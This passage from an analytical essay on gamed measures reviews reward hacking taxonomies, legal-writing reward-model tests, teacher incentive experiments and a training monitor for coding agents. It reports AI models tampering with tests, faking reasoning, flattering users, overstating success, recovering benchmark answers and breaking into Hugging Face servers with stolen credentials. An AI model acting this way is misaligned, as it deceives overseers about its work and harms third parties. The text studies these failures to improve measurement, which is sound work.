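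Errors like these matter most for rare categories. If we know how often a labeller catches true cases (its detection rate) and how often it wrongly flags other cases (its false-alarm rate), we can correct the share it reports:

true share = (labelled share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the labeller catches 90% of true reward hacking and wrongly flags 4% of everything else. A labelled share of 6.0% then implies a true share of 2.3%. If it catches only half and wrongly flags nothing, the true share is 12%. The site's summary gives neither rate, and the labeller's confidence scores can't replace them, because a wrong label can have a high score.

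### Three mistakes in designing a reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort rewards by the designer's mistake. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations and trained models of different sizes on each. In the traffic simulation, the true goal is short journeys with little acceleration, which would cut carbon emissions. The last column shows how many rewards in each class, across all four simulations, lowered performance on the true goal.

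| Mistake | Meaning | Traffic example | Did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The reward counts the right things in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for acceleration | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | The reward uses a different quantity to capture the same idea | Average speed in place of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The reward covers only some places or times | Monitoring speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | 1 of 1 |

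The ontological mistake led only the larger models to block the entry ramps, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. Smaller models let the cars join the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little.

Depending on the class, the repair may be to change the weights, measure something else or measure in more places. But nine hand-written examples are too few to tell which mistake is the most dangerous, and the answer depends on the kind of optimisation pressure. Pan and colleagues list their misweighted reward for an Atari game as harmless, but in another of their experiments, longer training on a misweighted Atari reward first improved performance on the true goal and then reduced it.

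The boundaries are also less clear than the definitions suggest. Pan and colleagues class a reward in a pandemic simulation as ontological because it ignores political costs, but we could equally call it misweighted, with those costs given a weight of zero. We could describe a reward that ignores local streets the same way.

Some failures do not fit the scheme. In another version of the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some models found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on. The bug was in the simulator, so better reward weights would not have removed it.

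### Compression and four levels of exploitation

A survey from April 2026 proposes a single explanation for reward hacking in large models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call it the proxy compression hypothesis. People care about many qualities of an answer, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. If z stands for all of them, the score is

e = C(z)

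where C compresses the qualities into one number. Very different answers can therefore get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument might both earn full marks, for instance. Training then tends to favour whichever is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues add that when developers update the evaluator and the model together, the two may settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

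The hypothesis explains well why a model can learn to fake its reasoning when only the final answer counts. It is less useful for prediction, because the survey offers no way to measure compression and a compressed score can still rank answers correctly. The survey also predicts that hacking will get worse as models become more capable, but the evidence from tests of AI agents is mixed.

Wang and colleagues use the hypothesis to sort reward hacking into four levels.

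| Level | What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to score well | Padding an answer to make it longer |
| Representation | The evaluator's inability to see how the model reached its answer | Inventing reasoning to support a guess |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the particular judge | Wording an answer to trigger an AI judge's approval |
| Environment | The tests, logs and tools around the evaluation | Rewriting a test so that it always passes |

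The levels are useful for choosing a defence, because a better judge won't help if the model can edit the test files. But Wang and colleagues also present them as stages that models pass through as they grow more capable, which is doubtful. GenProg arrived at an environment-level exploit, deleting its answer files, through random changes and selection, without any understanding of what the files were for.

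The boundaries between the survey's levels are also unclear. It places sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, at the feature level, but also describes a "representation-level" form in which the model builds an argument for the user's belief and leaves out the evidence against it. Wang and colleagues say that simple penalties can fix the surface form but not the representation-level one, so the choice of level affects the remedy.

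### A scheme for legal writing

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, made a scheme for law, policy and compliance that is more specific than sorting by level. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each good answer to contain one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results under an attorney's supervision. This produced 784 pairs in eight subcategories. Liu and colleagues measured how often eight reward models scored the good answer higher than the flawed one. The last column gives the average across the eight models, and guessing would give 50%.

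| Category | Flaw in the bad answer | Good answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Surface mimicry | Cites invented cases | 77% |
| Surface mimicry | Adds legal jargon without substance | 78% |
| Surface mimicry | Adds real citations that don't support the point | 71% |
| Broken reasoning | Leaves out part of a legal test | 62% |
| Broken reasoning | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 97% |
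| Sycophancy | Bends the reasoning towards the result the user wants | 84% |
| Sycophancy | Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 87% |
| Sycophancy | Removes caveats that the law requires | 60% |

The scheme's detail helps developers see what to fix, which an average for each category would not show. The reward models nearly always detected a reversed burden of proof but often missed an incomplete legal test, although both flaws count as broken reasoning. The same detail means that the scheme applies to little else. It has no category for tampering, because a written answer can't change the program that scores it.

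The team decided how many pairs to make for each subcategory, so the counts, between 89 and 100, don't measure how often the flaws occur. The bad answers were written to instructions that asked for these flaws, so the results show which mistakes a reward model would overlook, not which ones a model would learn in training. A bad answer can also contain more than one flaw. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, a tenant facing eviction asks what to do. The bad answer cites an invented case, but it also omits the advice to file a response with the court on time. A reward model could prefer the good answer because it includes that advice, without detecting the invented case.

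### Three incidents in each scheme

Real incidents are harder to place than examples written for a category. Rogero describes three that differ widely. In an early case, a boat went in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing a race. In 2026, OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it mentioned these creatures more often, and OpenAI used their answers to train further models, which also did so. The third is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which the OpenAI models used stolen credentials and an unknown flaw in third-party software.

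| Scheme | Circling boat | Goblins | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | Misspecified fitness function | Misspecified fitness function | Unintended debugging |
| Pan and colleagues | Ontological or misweighting | Ontological or misweighting | Scope, at a stretch |
| Wang and colleagues | Feature or representation | Feature | Representation or environment |
| Liu and colleagues (legal categories) | – | – | – |
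| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Reward hacking | Other misalignment | Reward hacking, unauthorised access and credential misuse |

When an incident fits two categories, the choice between them often depends on what the designer wanted. If the boat's designer cared only about finishing, rewarding points for power-ups was an ontological mistake because they were the wrong quantity to reward. If the designer wanted the boat to both collect power-ups and finish, the weights were wrong, and a larger bonus for finishing might fix the problem.

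The Hugging Face attack fits two levels of the survey's scheme. The survey lists "benchmark gaming" at the representation level, but breaking into a company's servers clearly belongs at the environment level. New test questions would address the benchmark gaming and stronger containment would address the break-in, so a developer probably needs both. The attack fits Pan and colleagues' scheme badly because it happened during a test, where there was no training reward to correct. "Scope" is the nearest class, since the test scored the answers and not how the models got them.

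An invented legal citation is easy to classify in the legal scheme but similarly hard to classify in the survey's. It is a feature-level exploit if the reward model gives higher scores to text that appears to cite sources, and a representation-level exploit if the citation is part of an invented argument.

Allowing several labels removes much of the conflict, just as "adversarial" works better as a second label in the four-cause scheme. Thaman records every exploit category that applies to a run, out of six, and picks the main one by a fixed rule. Another researcher can then reproduce the counts, even if they would have chosen a different rule.

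### Why counts are not rates

The number of public reports of a failure depends on much more than how often it happens:

reports = sessions × share with the failure × chance that someone notices × chance that they post about it

If people use agents twice as much and the failure becomes a third less common, the number of reports still rises by a third. Rogero mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 tried 18 times to recover the answers to a benchmark and succeeded twice. Without the number of runs, we can't tell how common such attempts are.

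The last two terms of the formula vary widely between failures. A user would easily notice an agent deleting their files, but may never find out that it tampered with a test, because tampering makes the work look finished. Reward Hacking in the Wild has about fourteen times as many reports of destructive actions as of test tampering. But if a destructive action were 100 times as likely as test tampering to lead to a post, tampering would be about seven times as common as destructive actions.

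Experts too can miss failures that have no obvious signs. Rogero cites a study in which models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans had learned to recognise hospitals where pneumonia was common. The models did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places, but their original scores would not have led anyone to file a report.

A catalogue can therefore support estimates of frequency only if its compilers examine a known set of sessions, whether or not anybody complained about them. The research organisation Transluce did this with transcripts of real coding work. It looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and according to Rogero it found severe cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts in one dataset. This rate may not hold for people whose transcripts were not in the dataset.

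Reward hacking rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies count the same things. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts editing a test as hacking, even if the agent's final answer is right, but doesn't count only reading the tests. Roth and colleagues, by contrast, count opening a file that contains the solution. The experiments in *RH-Detect* (2026) used nine datasets with 72,384 entries in total. Each dataset had its own labelling scheme, one of which has 54 subcategories. Converting such datasets to a common format is useful for testing detectors, but it doesn't make their original labels mean the same thing.

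People also have to check the labels category by category, because one overall error rate would hide differences between categories. Three software engineers reviewed the examples in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) and accepted about 81%, but they rejected more in the subjective categories.

The check must include enough cases that the labeller passed over. Thaman reviewed 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but a sample of that size can't rule out misses in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. Reward Hacking in the Wild has 217 reports with the "reward hacking" label and 3,390 without it. If 6% of the reports without the label were missed cases, there would be about 200 of them, nearly as many as the labelled ones. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would require reading about 300 of the reports without the label and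 finding no reward hacking in any of them.

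## Features that keep a measure informative

Most remedies in these catalogues apply once a proxy has begun to fail. People who are still choosing a measure can look for features that make it harder to game. Each feature below has worked somewhere but can also fail.

### A score that costs more to fake than to earn

A score can separate good candidates from bad ones if the bad ones find it too expensive to get. The economist Michael Spence set out this condition in 1973, in a model of why employers pay more for education:

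cost of earning the score honestly < reward < cost of getting it without the quality

Suppose employers want to hire able workers and pay a premium of 10 to anyone who has completed a course. Each month of study costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 2. A six-month course then costs them 6 and 12, so only the able workers enrol, and the certificate is a reliable sign of ability. The same is true of any course between five and ten months long. A four-month course costs the less able workers only 8, so everyone enrols and employers can't use the certificate to identify able workers.

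A score that is hard to earn is therefore informative only if it is harder to earn for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. Even then, the work of earning it may have no other benefit. The course in this example need not teach anything, in which case employers learn who is able, but the able workers waste six months.

The condition depends on the size of the reward. If the premium rises from 10 to 20, less able workers gain 8 by taking the six-month course, and the certificate no longer distinguishes them from more able workers. Keeping the stakes low, as when a university underuses scores that applicants can manipulate, helps to preserve the condition. Inspections also help, by raising the expected cost of forgery. If a forged certificate costs 1, inspectors check one in five and the fine is 50, that expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11, just above the original premium. The independent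 audits in Gujarat similarly made false readings more expensive for auditors, and hardened test environments make shortcuts harder for AI agents to find.

New technology can also quickly make a measure easy to fake. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano gave an advanced economics class at Brown University a take-home midterm, and the average mark was 96 out of 100. The average on the final, which students sat in person, was 48. Of the 27 students who did not turn up for the final, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. *Evaluating Intelligence*, a commentary on the case, overstates AI's contribution by attributing the whole difference to it, since the two exams presumably asked different questions and students find it harder to work in an exam room. But students who didn't know the material used to need a knowledgeable friend to produce a perfect take-home paper, and now they can use AI.

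### An exam that covers the whole subject

Teaching to a test does little harm if the test covers everything teachers ought to teach. The teacher bonus experiment in Andhra Pradesh is probably the best evidence that this can work in practice.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 300 government-run rural primary schools to three groups of 100. In the first group, bonuses depended on the whole school's results. In the second, each teacher's bonus depended on their own pupils' results, and the third group had no bonuses. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in their pupils' average marks in mathematics and language, although the first five points earned nothing in the first year. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's pay.

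The researchers designed the scheme to guard against known kinds of gaming. Every pupil's improvement counted, so teachers had no reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test was treated as having made no progress, and later as having lost five points, which removed the incentive to keep weak pupils at home. Teams from outside the school ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally. They caught two cases of cheating in the second year and disqualified those involved.

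The tests mixed "mechanical" questions, which looked like textbook exercises, with "conceptual" ones that tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form. One mechanical question asked for 34 × 5, and 43% of pupils got it right. The matching conceptual question asked pupils to fill in the blank in 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 8 × □. Only 8% answered it correctly, though it is arguably easier.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the comparison schools by 0.28 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.16 in language. The average gain, 0.22, would move a typical pupil up nine places in a group of 100. The gains were almost identical on mechanical and conceptual questions. Schools that instead received an extra teacher or a grant for materials gained 0.08, although the teacher or grant cost more than the bonuses.

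Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, followed half of the bonus schools for five years. Pupils who spent all of primary school under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. They were also ahead by 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies, two subjects that never earned a bonus. Bonuses based on whole-school results did much worse, with no significant gain after five years. More than half of the original pupils had left or missed the tests by then, but the rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

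A formula from the economist George Baker, which Muralidharan and Sundararaman use, expresses the value of a broad test. The best bonus per point is

v × s × cos θ / (s² + hσ²)

where v is how strongly a teacher's work can raise learning, s is how strongly it can raise marks, h is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the marks. The angle θ measures how far the work that raises marks differs from the work that raises learning. If θ is zero, the two are the same. At 60° the best bonus is half as large, and at 90° it is zero. A test that samples more of the subject brings θ closer to zero.

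Muralidharan and Sundararaman add that a bonus can do good even if it causes some distortion, as long as pupils learn more than they would without it. That condition was easy to meet in rural India, where a quarter of teachers were absent on a typical day and fewer than half were teaching. The bonuses did not improve attendance, but teachers taught more when they were there. Much of the extra effort evidently filled time that had been idle, so teachers did not have to teach other subjects less.

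### Why a similar scheme did less in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) tested another bonus scheme in 50 Kenyan primary schools, chosen at random from a group of 100. For two years, the teachers of the older pupils could win prizes such as suits and tea sets if their school did well on the district's exams. Glewwe and colleagues also gave pupils a separate exam that carried no prizes. In the second year, this exam was mostly fill-in-the-blank, whereas the district's exams were almost entirely multiple choice.

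| | Andhra Pradesh | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| What earned a reward | Each point of average improvement | Being among the best or most improved schools |
| Size of reward | About 3% of a year's pay on average | 21–43% of a month's pay for winners |
| Gain on rewarded exams after two years | 0.28 in mathematics, 0.16 in language | 0.14 |
| Gain on unrewarded exams after two years | Positive in science and social studies | About zero |
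| Teachers' attendance | No improvement | No improvement |

The Kenyan schools' scores on the prize formula rose by 0.22 standard deviations, but about two thirds of this came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. In most subjects, the formula gave absent pupils a mark of 15, while a pupil who guessed every answer could expect 25. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but did not set more homework. Their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions.

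The breadth of the Indian tests may explain part of the difference, because drilling pupils in multiple-choice technique would have earned an Indian teacher less. But the schemes also differed in other ways, and the evidence is best for the difference between individual and shared rewards, which the Indian experiment assigned at random. Indian schools with shared bonuses had results somewhat like Kenya's. After the first year, they beat the comparison schools only on questions repeated from earlier tests, while schools with individual bonuses also did better on new ones. Neither experiment changed the content of the exam while keeping everything else the same, so nobody can say how much breadth contributed.

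Glewwe and colleagues also question whether all the Indian gains reflected learning. Some questions were multiple choice, so better exam technique could have raised marks even in unrewarded subjects. The later Indian results remove much of this objection, because the gains in mathematics and language hardly changed when Muralidharan left out multiple-choice and repeated questions. The Kenyan evidence is also less clear than the table suggests, because the difference between the gains on the rewarded and unrewarded exams could be due to chance.

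Even a broad test may not match a particular user's mix of tasks. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* models organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores, each with its own mix of tasks. If a system fails at 2% of summaries and 20% of calculations, it fails 11% of the time on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. An accounts department that gives it nine calculations for every summary will see it fail about 18% of the time.

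### When nobody can predict the questions

Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that a conceptual question becomes mechanical once teachers practise it often enough. Examiners therefore need new questions and must decide how much to reveal about them in advance. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this choice to deciding whether to tell drivers where the police are.

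In a hypothetical course with 100 topics, the exam has questions on 20 of them, and each right answer is worth 10 to a pupil. If the questions are secret, each topic has a one in five chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 2 on average. A quick pupil, for whom the effort of learning a topic is 1 on the same scale, will learn all 100. A slow pupil, for whom it is 4, will learn none. If the teacher announces the 20 topics, learning each of them is worth 10, so both pupils will learn only those 20.

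| What the teacher reveals | Topics the quick pupil learns | Topics the slow pupil learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| The 20 topics on the exam | 20 | 20 |
| A list of 40 topics that includes those 20 | 40 | 40 |

Lazear concludes that teachers should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what is required. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), uses this reasoning to recommend clearly defined tests for younger children and vaguer ones for more advanced students. The reasoning also supports keeping the locations of police patrols secret when there are many officers or the fines are high, since drivers will then obey the limit everywhere.

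A partial announcement can do better than either extreme for slow pupils. With a list of 40 topics, each has an even chance of coming up and is worth 5, just enough to make the slow pupil learn them all. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a similar result for policing, where random bursts of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

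The announced exam motivates the slow pupil but is not informative. Both pupils get full marks after learning a fifth of the course, as would someone who had learned all of it. The secret exam separates them perfectly, but the slow pupil learns nothing. A school that needs to both motivate and rank pupils may therefore want two different exams.

Uncertainty about the scoring rule can also stop people neglecting part of their work. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer examine this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks and finds one slightly easier. If every hour earns the same on either task, the worker spends all ten on the easier one. If the employer tosses a coin afterwards to decide which task to pay for, a worker who did only one might earn nothing, so a cautious worker will split the time.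 The employer has to pay more to compensate for this risk, so the approach makes most sense when the tasks are far more valuable together and the worker's preference between them is weak.

A worker who doesn't mind risk has no reason to split their time, because the average pay is the same either way. This matters for AI training, since standard reinforcement learning also maximises an average. Drawing a few tests at random from a large hidden set has roughly the same effect as scoring the model on the whole set. It helps because the whole set covers more of the goal, but it doesn't help with weaknesses that all the tests share.

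### Several measures with different errors

Averaging several measures reduces the error if they go wrong for different reasons. If there are k measures, each has an error with variance Var(D), and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error in their average has variance

Var(D) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance of the average error shrinks towards zero as k grows. Otherwise it never falls below ρ × Var(D), however many measures we add. In the earlier example, where ability and error both had a variance of 1, one exam had a correlation of 0.71 with ability. The average of four exams with independent errors has a correlation of 0.89. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, four exams reach only 0.78. An unlimited number would reach 0.82, the same as two exams with independent errors.

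Shared errors also weaken a held-out measure. In that example, the school with the highest mark out of 100 schools scored about 3.5, but its expected ability was about 1.8. It would score about 1.8 on average on a second exam with independent errors, which would reveal that the first mark was inflated. If the errors on the two exams had a correlation of 0.5, it would average about 2.6 on the second, and the authority would see only half of the inflation.

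The Kenyan experiment may contain a real example. In the first year, the unrewarded exam was also multiple choice, and the estimated gains on the two exams were almost identical, at 0.05 standard deviations each. In the second year, the unrewarded exam changed format, and the estimated gains were 0.14 on the rewarded exam and −0.02 on the unrewarded one. The format may not be the whole explanation, because teachers had also had more time to learn how the prizes worked. Still, an authority that had kept two multiple-choice exams could easily have mistaken better exam technique for learning.

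The same problem affects AI models that judge other models' work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, used two Qwen models to score web pages built by eight AI models. The judges ranked the eight models almost identically, and their rankings were close to people's. But in direct comparisons between two pages, the judges agreed with people only 34–41% of the time. Some disagreements may have been over pages of similar quality. Still, agreement between two related judges is weak evidence that either is right about a particular page, and training depends on scores for particular attempts.

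Judges that used the code and still images all gave higher scores to longer code, so a model trained against them wrote more and more of it. The Qwen team had more success with a judge that was given the code and browser recordings of buttons being clicked and forms being filled in on the finished page. The model's output stayed about the same length, and its scores on new tasks were higher. The recordings gave this judge evidence that the model could not improve by padding the code.

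Independent measures may also stop being independent once people are rewarded for scoring well on them, because people then look for actions that raise all the scores at once.

### A check that follows from the goal's definition

A proof checker avoids most of these problems because it tests exactly what mathematicians require of a valid proof, which is that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a permitted rule. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and proof checkers have verified some of the proofs.

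A proof checker's advantage over a human or AI judge grows with the number of proofs a prover tries. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If a prover submits 1,000 different bad proofs, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. Fallible judges therefore need limits on optimisation. A correct proof checker accepts no invalid proof, so a prover can submit a trillion attempts without making an accepted proof any less trustworthy. The checker could contain a bug that an extensive search might find, but running the proof through a second, independently written checker greatly reduces this risk.

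The formal statement can still differ from what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants a proof about every even number greater than 2, but the formal version also requires the number to be prime. No even number greater than 2 is prime, so no number meets the conditions, and a prover can establish any conclusion about such numbers in a line or two. The checker would rightly accept the proof. People therefore still have to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof. They can also ask the prover for an example that meets all the conditions, which would immediately reveal this mistake.

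Programmers can sometimes use the same method. The specification of a sorting program is short: the output must be in order and contain exactly the items in the input. An agent could write the program together with a proof that it meets the specification. But if the programmer left out the requirement about the items, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Few programs have a specification this short, so developers usually rely on partial checks.

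### Why one check is not enough for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed check can keep guiding a coding agent as the agent improves. It judges checks by whether developers can run them cheaply at scale, whether they reflect what the user wants and whether they resist gaming. According to the Qwen team, each of the common options has two of these three qualities.

| Check | Cheap at scale | Reflects what the user wants | Withstands gaming |
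|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Yes | Only a thin layer of it | Fairly well |
| An AI model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

"Fairly well" overrates software tests, given the team's own results. When they trained a Qwen model on test results alone, more than half of its passes on one standard benchmark involved a suspected shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. Tests can also give the wrong result for honest work. Some that the team reviewed required the answer to repeat a spelling mistake from the original program. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) also cites several recent studies of faulty tests and concludes that tests are not a sufficient reward for coding agents.

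To fix this, the Qwen team used a monitor that checked the full record of the agent's commands, file edits and network access, and penalised suspicious patterns. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined a sample of attempts and added any new tricks to the list of patterns. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no suspected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
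| Passed the tests with a suspected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who saw only the test results would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. The rise in apparently honest passes is probably mostly real, since a model that can no longer look up answers has to solve the problems. But the team measured the improvement with the same monitor they had trained against, so the model may still be taking some shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The AI reviewer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because its findings also feed into the penalties.

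The team also tried learning from users, who know best what they wanted. They collected more than half a million rounds of conversation between software engineers at the company and a coding assistant. Of the engineers' replies after the opening requests, 76.6% gave no clear verdict, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% positive. A reply with no clear verdict is ambiguous, because people tend to move on to the next request when the work is good, but they also can't complain about a fault they haven't noticed.

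The argument is convincing for tests and AI judges, but the paper states its conclusion too broadly. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. An agent can still prove that one program is correct. A proof checker is a fixed check that remains reliable as provers improve. Provers do eventually run out of unsolved problems to learn from, but they can use the same checker on new ones.

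### Narrower domains and simpler metrics

The Qwen team responds to gaming by adding more checks and updating them continually. Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, would instead use simpler metrics that are harder to game and confine models to clearly defined domains such as legal work, so that the checks have less to cover. Acemoglu argues that developers train one general model against a series of imperfect measures, such as user approval and the rate of completed tasks, and that each round may add a skill while distorting the model's behaviour elsewhere. Acemoglu cites the attack on Hugging Face, where an agent recognised that the break-in was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

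Acemoglu presents the diagnosis as a suspicion, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some models that learned to cheat on programming tasks later misbehaved on unrelated tasks, but others did not. A narrow domain should still help, because designers can test more of the situations the model will face and give it fewer tools to misuse. For example, an agent without network access could not have broken into another company's servers.

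In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that confining AI to safe domains would slow discovery and leave experimentation to a few organisations. Gans adds that most present uses of AI would never have come about under such limits. Gans would prefer to deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with people's failings. Like stopping training once a held-out measure falls, this works only if the harm is visible and reversible.

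Simplicity also has a drawback that Gans does not mention. A simple metric is easier to inspect, but it usually leaves more out, as the "hello" nurse's five-minute target did. In legal work, how easily a citation can be checked depends on the question. A program can look up whether a cited case exists in a database. It is much harder to check whether the case supports the argument, and reward models often failed to detect when a real case did not.
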